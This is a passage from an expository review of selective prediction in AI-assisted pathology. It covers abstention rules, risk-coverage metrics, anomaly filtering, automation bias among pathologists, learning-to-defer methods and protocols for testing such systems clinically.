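Chow's rule depends on the true probability of error, and a softmax probability can be a very poor estimate of it on an anomalous slide. Suppose that 90% of slides that look a certain way are lymphomas, 9.5% are adenocarcinomas and 0.5% are squamous cell carcinomas. A model trained only on the two carcinomas has learned only their proportions relative to each other, so it gives such a slide a 95% probability of adenocarcinoma. It assigns the same 95% to a second slide whose true probability of adenocarcinoma is 95%, with no chance of lymphoma. The true probability of error is 90.5% for the first slide and 5% for the second, but no cut-off on the model's confidence can separate them.

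Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023) proved in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* that, when one class is missing from training, a cut-off on the top probability in some cases leads to the wrong decision wherever the developers set it.

The remedy is to add the chance that the slide is anomalous, $a(x)$. If the model is always wrong on anomalous slides, and its top probability $p_{\max}$ is accurate for in-scope ones, the chance of error is

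$$e(x) = a(x) + \big(1-a(x)\big)\big(1-p_{\max}(x)\big)$$

A slide with a 3% chance of being anomalous and a top probability of 96% has a 6.9% chance of error. If the limit is 5%, the system should withhold its result, even though the 3% and 4% risks are each below the limit. Separate 5% thresholds for the anomaly score and uncertainty would miss this case.

The optimal rule that Narasimhan and colleagues derived combines the same two quantities: the chance of an in-scope error, and the ratio of how common such an input is among anomalies to how common it is among in-scope cases. Because that ratio is unknown, they substitute an existing anomaly score. Their combined rules were competitive with earlier methods on standard image collections, which did not include tissue slides. A laboratory would still have to convert a distance between features into a probability, which requires knowing how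 common anomalies are and how they tend to score.

### Risk-coverage curves

Laboratories will differ in how serious they consider an error, so researchers often report results for every possible threshold. They rank the test slides by the system's confidence in its predictions, from highest to lowest, and calculate the error rate for the top slide, the top two, and so on through the whole test set. Plotting these error rates against the share of slides answered gives the risk-coverage curve. If the confidence score is useful, the curve stays low and rises mainly at the right, where the slides with the least confident predictions are added.

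The area under the curve (AURC) condenses it into one number, the average selective risk over all levels of coverage:

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{\text{errors among the top } k}{k}$$

A lower average is better. Its weakness is that $k$ is tiny at the start, so an error on the most confident slide makes the selective risk 100% at the first step and 50% at the second. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) gives the exact weight of each error. In a test set of 1,000 slides, an error at the top of the ranking counts about 11 times as much as one in the middle.

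Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, showed that this can make a worse system look better. They propose replacing selective risk with generalised risk, which is the number of answered errors divided by all slides, including the withheld ones. The area under the new curve (AUGRC) is

$$\text{AUGRC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{\text{errors among the top } k}{N}$$

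An error at the top now counts only twice as much as one in the middle. A small made-up example shows the difference:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Ten slides, most confident first (✗ = error) | ✗✓✓✓✓✓✓✓✓✗ | ✓✓✗✗✓✓✓✗✓✓ |
| Accuracy | 80% | 70% |
| Chance that an error ranks below a correct answer | 50% | 43% |
| AURC | 0.303 | 0.286 |
| AUGRC | 0.11 | 0.18 |

System A is more accurate and ranks its errors better, but its AURC is worse because of one confident mistake. The AUGRC puts the systems in the right order. On a large test set, it depends only on the accuracy $A$ and on the chance $R$ that an error ranks below a correct answer:

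$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-R)\,A\,(1-A) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-A)^2$$

Traub and colleagues compared the two measures on six image collections, including one of lymph-node tissue, using 13 confidence scores. The top three scores differed between the measures on five of the six collections. In one comparison on everyday photographs, the less accurate method, which also had the poorer ranking, got the better AURC, largely because the other method made a few confident errors. The photographs behind such errors were ambiguous or mislabeled. The same problem could easily arise in pathology, where a confident prediction is sometimes counted as an error because the reference diagnosis is wrong.

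Confident errors arguably deserve a heavy penalty, since a threshold can remove them only by withholding nearly every other prediction. But the AURC gives them extra weight because it includes thresholds at which the system would report results for only a handful of slides, and no laboratory would use those thresholds. Traub and colleagues suggest computing the area only over relevant levels of coverage. Once a laboratory has fixed its threshold, they regard selective risk as the right measure, since it describes the risk for a patient whose result the system reports.

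The slope of the generalised curve at any point is the error rate among slides right at the threshold, so Chow's rule corresponds to the point where the slope equals $C_r/C_e$. To the right of that point, giving an extra answer does more harm on average than sending the slide for review.

Areas from different papers are hard to compare. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) calculates the AURC separately for each of five test groups and warns that pooling them can change the result appreciably, because each group's confidence values come from a different calibration. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) reports both areas, so readers can at least see whether the choice of measure affects the ranking.

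### A curve for 32 cancer types

*TAP-Path* (Hasan, Yeafi and Islam, 2026) plots risk-coverage curves for a slimmed-down version of the foundation model Virchow2. The model sorts images into 32 types of cancer, using 12 tiles from each image. On 3,859 test images, its accuracy was 88.0% with no withholding and about 99.2% when predictions were withheld for the 40% of images with the lowest confidence.

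The number of misclassified images falls from about 464 to about 19. The system withholds 1,544 results to avoid roughly 445 errors, or about 3.5 reviews per avoided error if the reviewers are always right. The first predictions withheld are often wrong, while those withheld as coverage nears 60% are mostly right, so the number of reviews needed to avoid each further error rises steeply. A laboratory willing to do at most 3.5 reviews to avoid an error should therefore stop well before it has withheld 40% of results. The Berlin detector for stomach biopsies similarly cleared far fewer cases when it had to catch 99% of anomalies instead of 95%.

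In about 90% of pairs of one wrong and one correct answer, the wrong answer had lower confidence. Given this figure and the accuracy, the formula above gives an AUGRC of about 1.7%, compared with 6.0% for a random score and 0.7% for a perfect one. The confidence score therefore achieves most of the possible improvement over a random score on this test set.

The task was easier than routine work in one respect, because every image belonged to one of the 32 types. Hasan and colleagues also tested the model on 433 images from another collection. It ranked errors almost as well there, but those images covered only two of the types. The researchers don't present the curves as proof of clinical safety.

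Withholding can also leave many errors in the answers that are kept. *PathoJev* (2026) describes a model that answers questions about whole slides. On one set of questions, it was 93.2% accurate on the half it was most confident about, so nearly 7% of those answers were still wrong.

### An illustration with 1,000 slides

None of these test sets had a realistic mixture of ordinary and anomalous slides, so the following calculation uses invented numbers to show how the two kinds of withholding combine. Of 1,000 slides, 20 are anomalous and the model misreads all of them. It also misreads 5% of the other 980, or 49 slides, for a total of 69 errors.

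The laboratory first adds an anomaly filter that performs as TRUECAM's did in one test, catching 98% of anomalous slides but also flagging 13.1% of in-scope ones. We assume the flagged in-scope slides are a random selection. The laboratory then withholds results on the most uncertain tenth of the remaining slides, which we assume contain half of the remaining errors.

| System | Slides reviewed | Slides answered | Errors among answers | Selective risk |
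|---|---|---|---|---|
| No withholding | 0 | 1,000 | 69 | 6.9% |
| Anomaly filter | 148 | 852 | 43 | 5.0% |
| Filter and uncertainty score | 233 | 767 | 21–22 | 2.8% |

Only about 13% of the slides the filter flags are anomalous. The filter avoids 26 errors, including about six on in-scope slides that it happened to flag. It requires 5.7 reviews per error avoided, compared with 4.0 for the uncertainty score and 4.9 for the two together.

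On these figures, the uncertainty score seems to avoid more errors per prediction withheld, but the filter catches a different kind of error. If the anomalies include lymphomas and the in-scope errors are mostly confusions between neighbouring grades, avoiding one error with the filter could matter as much as avoiding many with the uncertainty score.

Whether withholding predictions is worthwhile depends on how bad an error is compared with a review. If one error is as bad as 20 reviews, withholding reduces the combined burden of errors and reviews from the equivalent of 1,380 reviews to about 663. If an error is only as bad as three reviews, withholding raises the total from 207 to almost 300, and the laboratory would do better to use the model's prediction for every slide.

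Some performance measures implicitly set how much a false flag counts relative to a wrong diagnosis. Hendrickx and colleagues describe one that reports the share of slides the system either answers correctly or withholds when it would have been wrong. On this measure, the system scores 93% with no withholding and only 79% with both steps. The measure counts a false flag as heavily as a wrong diagnosis, which almost no pathologist would accept.

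The filter's value also depends heavily on how common anomalies are. With two anomalous slides in 1,000 instead of 20, it would flag 133 slides and avoid between eight and nine errors, which is nearly 16 reviews per error avoided. With no anomalous slides, it would in effect choose slides for review at random, and avoiding each error would take 20 reviews. A real filter might do somewhat better, because the in-scope slides it flags are unusual and the model may misread them more often. But it can't select slides based on the model's errors, and Hendrickx and colleagues note that a filter that works separately from the model can't always make use of the model's mistakes and often performs worse as a result.

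Reviewers' errors reduce the benefit further. The model would have been right on about 80% of the 233 flagged slides. If pathologists misread 3% of the flagged slides, they make seven errors of their own, and the number of reviews per error avoided rises to nearly six. If they misread more than about 20%, withholding causes more errors than it prevents. An error rate that high is unlikely on slides of the wrong organ, but pathologists disagree about that often on some borderline grades.

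### UPATHLN and "100% conditional sensitivity"

A laboratory where pathologists currently read every slide needs to know how much of that reading software can safely take over. *High-sensitivity pan-cancer AI assessment of lymph node metastasis via uncertainty quantification* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this question with UPATHLN, a system that looks for cancer in lymph nodes. Surgeons often remove nodes along with a tumour, and pathologists can spend most of the reading time on nodes that turn out to be healthy.

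The team used 26,229 lymph nodes from patients with cancers of 14 organs. The system reached an AUROC of 0.986 in internal validation. A separate module estimates uncertainty and flags nodes that the classifier may have wrongly called negative, for a pathologist to review. In both the development and the independent test groups, the module flagged every metastasis the classifier had missed, including those from cancers of seven organs that were absent from the training data. The system also reduced the number of negative nodes needing review by 73.2%.

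In *UPATHLN*, a podcast episode about the study, Zuraw explains that the module learns to predict how large the classifier's error will be on a given piece of tissue, while the classifier stays fixed. Zuraw also reports that in the independent test on more than 16,000 nodes, the module flagged all 60 metastases that the classifier alone missed. False alarms and uncertainty flags still sent 26.8% of negative nodes to a pathologist.

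Wang and colleagues call the result 100% "conditional" sensitivity. They count a metastasis as found if the classifier detects it or the module flags it, on the condition that the pathologist then recognises every flagged metastasis. If the pathologist recognised only 54 of the 60, six would still be missed. These 60 were also difficult for the classifier, and some of them may be difficult for people too.

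Pathologists sometimes miss metastases. PanCAM, another lymph-node model, identified 120 patients in stored cases whose metastases pathologists had missed, and 21 more in a prospective validation, according to a summary of the study on cancer.fr (2026). CancerNetwork's *AI based model demonstrates potential clinical application in bladder cancer* describes a third model that found metastases in 13 patients whom pathologists had classified as negative. If a reference diagnosis contains such a mistake and the software also overlooks the metastasis, the software's error doesn't count as a miss.

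The module caught all 60 of the classifier's misses, but a module that lets through up to about 5% of misses could also do this by chance. The uncertainty is greater if several of the nodes came from the same patient. The result is still strong for stored slides, particularly for the organs absent from training.

The 73.2% saving is harder to judge, because a laboratory could also catch more metastases by lowering the classifier's cut-off. The uncertainty module is worth having if it sends fewer healthy nodes to review than a lower cut-off would at the same sensitivity. Two other systems give only a rough comparison, because both covered a narrower range of cancers than UPATHLN. In the bladder cancer study, pathologists could exclude 80% to 92% of negative slides while the model kept 100% sensitivity. *Weakly supervised artificial intelligence for multi-cancer detection of lymph node metastasis*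 cites a commercial breast cancer tool that found all 46 metastases in a test but correctly cleared only 41.5% of the negatives.

If preventing one missed metastasis justifies 500 reviews, clearing 732 of every 1,000 negative nodes is worthwhile as long as it causes fewer than about 1.5 extra misses. Extra misses should be counted relative to what pathologists would have found by reading those nodes.

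### Who loses coverage

The average is 73.2%, but some patient groups benefit less than others. According to Zuraw, UPATHLN flagged 5% to 10% of nodes for most cancers absent from its training data, but 30.2% for penile cancer, whose metastases have unusual and complex shapes. It flagged 32.6% for lung cancer, with much of this due to anthracotic pigment, the soot that collects in the lymph nodes of people who smoke or breathe polluted air. The pigment doesn't affect the diagnosis, but it makes these patients' nodes more likely to need a review.

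Patients with rare diseases lose the most coverage when the system works as intended. Olsson and colleagues tested a prostate system that withheld its result on 22% of ordinary biopsies but on 80% of those with rare findings. In *TAP-Path*, Hasan and colleagues combined precision and sensitivity into a single score for each cancer type. The score was 0.996 for prostate cancer but 0.378 for mesothelioma and 0.174 for rectal cancer. A laboratory that withheld 40% of results overall would presumably withhold a far larger share of those for mesothelioma and rectal cancer.

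A hospital that prepares its slides unusually can lose coverage across its whole caseload. Suppose a developer sets the anomaly threshold to flag 5% of in-scope slides, and the scores follow a bell curve. If another hospital's stain raises every score by one standard deviation, the system will flag 26% of that hospital's in-scope slides. A shift of two standard deviations raises this to 64%, even if the model would have read the slides just as well. Such a hospital may have bought the software because it had too few pathologists.

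Lower coverage isn't always a disadvantage for patients, since a pathologist reviews the flagged cases. The harm depends on how long the review takes and how good it is. Forcing the system to answer equally often for every group would be a mistake, because it would then report results that there is good reason to distrust. More training slides from groups with lower coverage, or local calibration, would address the cause of the difference.

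The more serious problem arises when a group has many errors that the system is confident about. Withholding can then make the reported results worse for that group while improving the average. In this made-up example, the system withholds all low-confidence results:

| | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| Slides | 900 | 100 |
| Correct answers (low-confidence ones) | 810 (90) | 60 (40) |
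| Errors (low-confidence ones) | 90 (70) | 40 (10) |
| Accuracy with no withholding | 90% | 60% |
| Coverage after withholding | 82% | 50% |
| Accuracy of remaining answers | 97% | 40% |

Withholding raises overall accuracy from 87% to 94%, but the smaller group receives fewer answers, and most of those are wrong. A developer who checked only overall accuracy would conclude that withholding had worked.

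Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) studied withholding on five collections of photographs, X-rays and text, and found that it can widen accuracy gaps between groups (*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*). Average accuracy always rose as the models withheld more predictions, but on one collection of photographs the worst-served group's accuracy fell. On a language task, withholding half the answers raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, but the next-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap grew from 12 points to 20.

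The X-ray example is the closest to pathology. The model had to detect fluid around the lungs, which doctors often treat with a chest tube. It could therefore learn to detect the tube instead and fail on patients who had fluid but no tube. Those patients may be the ones still awaiting diagnosis. For this group, withholding sometimes raised accuracy slightly and sometimes lowered it. A pathology model that has learned a hospital's stain instead of the tumour could fail in the same way, making highly confident errors whenever the stain is misleading.

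Jones and colleagues also compared each model with a hypothetical one that made the same numbers of correct and incorrect predictions but distributed them without regard to group. The real models did worse than the hypothetical ones for the worst-served group. The researchers then trained models to have similar accuracy across groups before any withholding, and withholding predictions from these models improved accuracy for every group. This training requires developers to know each training case's group, which is feasible for hospital, scanner or sex, but not for an unrecorded subtype.

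Later results from pathology are more encouraging but incomplete. Technology Networks' *New framework renders AI trustworthy for cancer subtyping* reports that TRUECAM improved fairness across sex and race, but the tests did not measure each group's selective risk (the error rate among predictions the system does not withhold). A system can narrow the accuracy gap between groups across all patients while its confident errors remain concentrated in one group.

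## Handing flagged cases to pathologists

Withholding a result prevents an error only if the pathologist who takes over diagnoses the case correctly. UPATHLN's perfect score on lymph nodes depends on the assumption that they do. Pathologists' accuracy depends partly on what the software shows them, because a wrong suggestion can mislead even an experienced pathologist.

### From flag to sign-out

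When the software flags a slide, it records which check the slide failed, and this is often enough to choose the next step. A blurred scan goes back to the laboratory. A slide with a high anomaly score goes to a pathologist who knows the rarer diseases of that organ. If the model can't distinguish between two listed diagnoses, another stain may show which is correct.

Giving the reason for a flag also helps the pathologist know what to look for. *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool*, a July 2026 study of prostate biopsies, describes a model that called three of 41 benign slides malignant, two of them in the highest grade group. Folded tissue or a staining fault caused all three errors. A pathologist who reads "fold across the tissue" can check the fold, but one who reads "grade group 5" may search for cancer instead. The stated reason should claim no more than the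 score measured. It should say "unlike the training slides" rather than "possible rare disease", because most slides that an anomaly filter flags may be in scope.

The pathologist then needs the whole slide, the request form and any earlier biopsies, as for any other case. One named person should be responsible for the case, since a shared list of "AI exceptions" can easily go unread.

A time limit matters because ordinary waits are already long. In *Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage and Diagnostic Support for Gastric Biopsies*, Aslam, Phillips and colleagues (2026) found that routine stomach biopsies at three Welsh health boards took a median of 14 to 26 working days from collection to report. A flagged case should keep its original deadline, counted from the day the specimen was collected. If the assigned pathologist hasn't opened it within, say, one working day, the system can reassign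 it.

The pathologist may order further stains or ask a colleague for a second opinion, which is more useful if the colleague reads the slide before seeing the first diagnosis or the software's. *Majority Voting of Doctors Improves Appropriateness of AI Reliance in Pathology* (2024) gives some support for using several readers, since majority decisions led to more appropriate use of AI advice. At sign-out, the pathologist's diagnosis becomes the result. The laboratory should also store the reason for the flag, the withheld result and whether the pathologist saw it.

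Once a pathologist has diagnosed a flagged case, developers can use it to train the model. Flagged cases are valuable for training because they show what the model has yet to learn. Calibration, however, needs a random sample of all cases, including those the system answered. Flagged cases alone would be much harder than the ordinary caseload, so calibrating on them would loosen the cutoff, lengthen the prediction sets and make the system withhold even more predictions. Pathologists should diagnose the random sample without seeing the automated results, or the model's mistakes may end up in the reference diagnoses.

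### When the flagging software fails

If the flagging software fails, the system must stop giving automated results and send every case to a pathologist. The classifier may still be running and producing plausible diagnoses, so the system needs an explicit rule to show no result unless every check has returned a valid score for that scan. A missing score counts as a flag. A programmer can easily make the mistake of filling in a missing anomaly score with zero, which makes the slide look ordinary because zero is the smallest possible distance from the training data.

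The filter can fail without any visible sign, for example by passing every slide after a software update. A laboratory can run a few known anomalous slides each morning and stop automated results if the filter misses them. Pathologists would then have to review the results issued since the last successful test.

If the flagging software fails, the workload also rises abruptly. In the earlier illustration, pathologists reviewed 233 of every 1,000 slides, but without the software they would have to read all 1,000. A laboratory that has reduced its staff to match the lower figure has no safe fallback, so it needs to agree on which cases to read first and arrange for extra readers.

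### Hide the result, show a warning or change the queue

The laboratory also has to decide what to do with the withheld result. It can hide the diagnosis and show only the reason for the flag, show the diagnosis with a warning that it may be invalid, or use the software only to move the case up the queue.

Hiding the result prevents a wrong diagnosis from influencing the pathologist, but it also hides correct diagnoses, which made up about 80% of the flagged cases in the illustration. Showing the result with a warning keeps the correct diagnoses available but relies on the pathologist to discount the wrong ones. Moving the case up the queue reveals less, though a pathologist who sees a routine biopsy at the top of the list can guess that it was flagged.

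The main argument for hiding results is automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion despite evidence against it. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) measured this bias in 28 pathology experts, nearly all of them pathologists. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI model's estimates on screen. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second countdown.

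The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA test and the only threshold that affected a decision. Among 560 estimates made with AI, 38 (7%) changed from right to wrong in line with a wrong suggestion, and 29 changed from wrong to right in line with a correct one. The average error still fell with AI, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

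Time pressure didn't make the right-to-wrong changes more common, with 19 in each condition. But the mistakes were larger under the countdown, with an average error of 27.8 points, compared with 19.4 without it.

The 7% figure could understate or overstate the AI's influence. Its denominator includes cases in which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong, so the rate among cases where this error was possible must be higher. But people also change their estimates when they see an image again, and the experiment had no second unaided reading to measure how often. The unaided round always came first, so practice may also explain some of the improvement.

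Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, analysed the same experiment further. They modelled each final estimate as a weighted combination of the expert's first estimate and the AI's:

$$\text{final} = \beta_0 + 0.55 \times \text{own estimate} + 0.44 \times \text{AI estimate}$$

For the same first estimate, an AI suggestion 20 points higher was associated with a final answer about nine points higher. The weight of the AI's suggestion in the final answer was 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it. More experienced participants relied on the AI less.

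Giving advice almost half the weight can be sensible if the advice is good. But the experts also moved toward the AI's answers when doing so made their own worse. The AI's detections were highly accurate on about half of the images, but many of the others led to large errors because they differed from the training data. A system that withheld results on unfamiliar images would aim to remove those erroneous suggestions.

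Experiments with X-rays found larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI product. Inexperienced radiologists were correct on 79.7% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and on 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so these gaps combine the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones.

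*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study from 2025, separates the two. Participants gave an answer before seeing the AI's heatmap and decision, then could revise it. Accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. If $e$ is the share of cases the AI gets wrong, showing its answer raises accuracy as long as

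$$13.4\,(1-e) > 4.8\,e$$

which holds until the AI is wrong on about 74% of cases. For students, who lost 9.6 points when the AI was wrong and gained 13.0 when it was right, the limit is about 58%.

On these figures, hiding every flagged result would be a mistake, because the model in the illustration was wrong on only about 20% of flagged cases. But the calculation treats all errors alike and assumes that the AI helps as much on flagged cases as on others. A model that can only choose between two carcinomas is always wrong on a lymphoma, so I would hide the diagnosis when the anomaly score caused the flag. When the model is uncertain between listed diagnoses, the pathologist could see its prediction set after recording a first reading. None of these experiments tested a warning on flagged cases, so it is unclear how well pathologists would heed one.

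### Does withholding remove help where it is needed most?

Pathologists need little help with easy slides, so a system that gives results on those and withholds them on hard ones may seem to help where it is least needed. Evidence that assistance is useful comes from a crossover study in *A Breast Vision Pathology Foundation Model for Real-world Clinical Utility* (2026), in which pathologists read breast slides with and without a model's probability score and heatmap, in rounds four weeks apart. Across 3,824 readings, AI assistance was associated with better performance, greater confidence and shorter reading times.

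*Digital Pathology with AI for Cervical Biopsies* (November 2025) bears more directly on the objection. Software and a second pathologist together identified 11 cases of moderate precancer or worse that the first pathologist had graded lower. Most came from biopsies with small or ambiguous abnormalities. Some of these findings may be due to the second pathologist rather than the software, and the researchers had deliberately included many abnormal cases.

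Part of the reply comes from the same study, in which the software was less reliable on adenocarcinoma in situ, a rare precancer of the glands, and the pathologist's review brought the number of cases correctly identified to 18 of 20. A case can be hard for the pathologist and even harder for the model, and the withheld prediction would then have been little help.

Withholding can also be temporary. If the pathologist records a diagnosis before seeing the model's, any disagreement gives them a reason to look again. This doesn't eliminate automation bias, since participants in the radiography experiment also answered first and still lost accuracy when the AI was wrong. But the first reading stays on record, so a colleague can see what changed. For borderline in-scope cases, delayed viewing seems better than permanent withholding, though it takes some extra time.

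### Learning to defer

Ordinary withholding depends on how likely the model is to be wrong. Learning to defer also takes into account how likely a person is to be right, as does the version of Chow's rule that allows for reviewers' mistakes. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) show in *When More Experts Hurt* that, with several experts and no penalty for consulting them, the optimal rule is to defer if the best expert for that slide is at least as likely as the model to be right. If the model has a 70% chance of being right about a slide, the slide goes to a pathologist with an 85% chance, but not to one with a 60% chance.

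The best-known medical example is CoDoC, short for Complementarity-driven Deferral-to-Clinical Workflow, which Google researchers and their collaborators published in *Nature Medicine* in July 2023. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, an earlier version of the paper, explain how it works. For each past case, CoDoC needs the diagnostic model's confidence score $z$, the clinician's opinion and the true answer. It never uses the image, so a hospital could add it to a commercial product without changing the product. In simplified form, it estimates

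$$A(z) = P(\text{clinician right}\mid z) - P(\text{AI right}\mid z)$$

and defers where $A(z)$ is positive. The full version also sets how much a missed disease counts against a false alarm. Because few past cases have any particular score, CoDoC smooths the estimates across neighbouring scores. It typically accepts the model's answer when the score is very low or very high and defers in between.

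In a simulation on stored British mammograms, CoDoC deferred to the usual process of two readers with arbitration. It detected as many cancers as that process alone, while recalls fell from 48 to 41 per 1,000 women and human readings from 2.1 to 0.7 per case. For tuberculosis screening with chest X-rays, it improved three of five commercial models. To find out why the other two didn't benefit, Dvijotham and colleagues trained CoDoC on the test cases themselves. Even then it gained almost nothing, so those models' confidence scores held too little information about when a radiologist would do better.

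CoDoC uses only the confidence score, so it can't separate the lymphoma from the typical adenocarcinoma either. In *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023) call the CoDoC research purely theoretical because it used historical data and took place outside clinics. The tests covered mammograms and chest X-rays, and no test in pathology appears to have been published.

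Researchers have tested other methods of learning to defer in pathology, but only on stored image patches. *Coverage-Constrained Human-AI Cooperation with Multiple Experts* (2024) used 6,160 patches from colon slides, each labelled by three pathologists. The original test set contained only patches on which all three agreed and so could not show which pathologist to trust, so the researchers also used test patches with conflicting labels. Liu and colleagues also used colon patches labelled by pathologists, and added simulated experts.

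Liu and colleagues mainly found that adding capable pathologists can make a system that chooses among them less accurate. Standard training treats each expert as an additional answer, which shrinks the differences between diagnoses. Suppose two diagnoses have probabilities of 60% and 40%, and each of ten pathologists would be right 80% of the time. Training divides both probabilities by 9, which is 1 plus the sum of the experts' accuracies, so the gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to about two. The model then learns the diagnoses less well. Liu and colleagues avoid this by counting only one expert per training case, the one the system currently rates highest among those who were right.

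*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) bears directly on the objection about lost help. In this newer version, the system can answer alone, defer to an unaided reader or, as a third option, defer to a reader who sees the AI's output. On 324 chest X-rays, the AI alone, unaided radiologists and radiologists with AI were all about 92% accurate. The three-way system reached 97.5% while deferring 38.2% of cases, whereas ordinary learning to defer stayed at 92.0%.

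The system reached the same 97.5% when its only input was the name of the finding, such as an enlarged heart. There were 14 possible findings, so a table of 14 entries could produce the same choices. The result therefore shows that AI help is more useful for some findings than for others, but not that the system can recognise the individual images on which help would mislead. The researchers also had to pool the radiologists into one average reader, and they simulated the effect of AI guidance on their two larger datasets.

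### The NHS Wales evaluation

The best evidence for changing only the queue comes from stomach biopsies in Wales, although the queue changes were simulated. Between March and June 2025, Aslam and colleagues uploaded 982 consecutive cases from three health boards to Ibex Gastric, a commercial system. Pathologists checked the tissue type, and the team excluded 134 cases (nearly 14%) as non-gastric, which left 848. The evaluation therefore doesn't show what the software would have done with the wrong tissue.

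The team set the alert thresholds on a separate group of 150 cases and then left them fixed. NHS pathologists wrote their primary reports without AI, and only afterwards did the team compare the software's findings with the reports. The results were:

| Finding | Cases | Detected by the software | 95% interval | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malignancy, including high-grade dysplasia | 40 | 40 (100%) | 91.2–100% | 23 |
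| Low-grade dysplasia or adenoma | 12 | 12 (100%) | 75.8–100% | 17 |
| Intestinal metaplasia | 98 | 93 (94.9%) | 88.6–97.8% | 11 |

The software found eight lesions that routine reading had missed. Seven were small areas of intestinal metaplasia, a change in the stomach lining that can precede cancer. The eighth was an adenocarcinoma in a case that a pathologist had signed out as a benign ulcer. The software raised false triage alerts in 39 of the 848 cases (4.6%), about five for every missed lesion it found. For cancer alone, it raised 23 false alerts and found one missed cancer.

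The perfect result for malignancy deserves some caution. Where the software's finding matched the original report, nobody read the slide again, so a cancer missed by both would not have been counted. Where the two differed, the reviewers knew the software's finding. At least five of the 13 authors worked for Ibex.

In the simulation, the software moved all 40 malignancies to the front, including six from the routine queue, along with 106 of 109 other important findings. It moved up about 66 of the 361 cases in the routine queue, and about one in 11 of those 66 had cancer. The figure of 66 counts both true and false alerts and assumes that no case had both.

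The time saved is uncertain. The routine waits of 14 to 26 working days start when the specimen is collected, and a flag that appears after scanning can't shorten the earlier steps. Moving 66 cases forward also pushes others back, including any with an important finding that the software misses. The simulation didn't measure how pathologists would respond to the new order.

One case shows the advantage of using a result only to decide which slides to read first. A patient's low-grade lymphoma had returned. The software did not raise its lymphoma alert, but it gave the affected area a high score for carcinoma. Carcinoma would have been the wrong diagnosis, but the high score was still a good reason to read the slide early.

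### Deciding which cases need another stain

An automated result can also determine which cases receive further tests. In prostate biopsies, pathologists often use immunohistochemistry to look for basal cells, which surround benign glands and are usually absent in cancer. The stain takes time and money, and many of the slides turn out to be benign. *Artificial intelligence-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis for reduced use of immunohistochemistry* (Blilie, Mulliqi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model could identify the slides that didn't need the stain.

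The study used 510 stored H&E slides from Norway, France and Switzerland, all from cases in which a pathologist had ordered the stain. The model recommended staining if it estimated the probability of cancer at above 1%, and otherwise supported a benign diagnosis. Following its recommendations would have avoided the stain on 44.4%, 42.0% and 20.7% of slides at the three sites, without missing any of the 250 slides with cancer. This result is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 1.2%, and possibly higher if the slides were not independent.

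At the usual 50% threshold, the model would have missed 22 slides with cancer. Blilie and colleagues reviewed them and found that most contained only tiny, ambiguous areas, but three showed high-grade cancer partly obscured by crushed or folded tissue. The 1% threshold caught all three. A separate check for damaged tissue would add protection, because a low predicted probability of cancer is weak evidence when the cells are obscured. The researchers tried several thresholds on the same slides, so the 1% threshold still needs to be tested on new cases.

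This design shows the automated result to a pathologist who is already unsure, when a wrong "benign" could do the most harm. Blilie and colleagues suggest that pathologists could at first keep ordering stains as usual and compare each result with the model's advice. The laboratory would save nothing during that period, but it would learn, before anyone relied on the advice, how many cancers the advice would have missed.

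## Testing the complete system before and during clinical use

Separate tests of a quality check, an anomaly filter and a classifier can't show how well they work together. The quality check changes the mix of slides that reaches the filter, the filter changes the mix that reaches the classifier, and the pathologist gets the slides that any of the three flag. A laboratory can test the whole system without risk to patients by running it silently. The software processes every case and stores its results, but nobody sees them, and pathologists report as usual.

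### A test protocol

The test should include every case that arrives in a fixed period, even badly stained cases and those sent by mistake, such as the non-gastric cases that the NHS Wales evaluation left out. The reviewers who set the reference diagnosis should not know the software's result. They should also reread a random sample of the cases on which the software and the original report agree, since both may have missed the same cancer.

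Before the first case arrives, the developers should write down the software version, every threshold and the planned analysis. Otherwise they can try 20 thresholds on the test cases and report only the best result. In *Small-lesion evidence under budgeted whole-slide acquisition*, Ahmed and Namira (2026) kept a dated ledger of 17 analyses of lymph-node slides. They count only one as confirmatory, because they had looked at the other test results many times and used them in later choices.

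All slides from one patient belong in the same set, whether it is used for training, choosing thresholds, calibration or testing. If one slide of a tumour is in the training set and another is in the test set, the model's test score counts correct predictions for a tumour it was trained on.

Testing should include at least one hospital and one scanner that are new to the system. The developers can test the system there twice, first with the original thresholds and then after calibration on a separate group of local patients. The first result shows how the system would perform if nobody noticed that the slides had changed, and the second shows what the hospital could expect after proper installation.

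Consecutive cases contain real anomalies, but not many. If 2% of 2,000 cases are anomalous, the test has 40 anomalies, perhaps including only one lymphoma. Developers can add rare diseases from the archive and constructed anomalies, such as sections that a technician has folded on purpose. Constructed faults let developers compare the same tissue with and without the fault, but they cover only faults that somebody thought of. The developers also decide how many of these slides to add, and that choice can strongly affect the results, as it did for TRUECAM's containment rate. They should therefore keep the results for added slides separate from those for consecutive cases.

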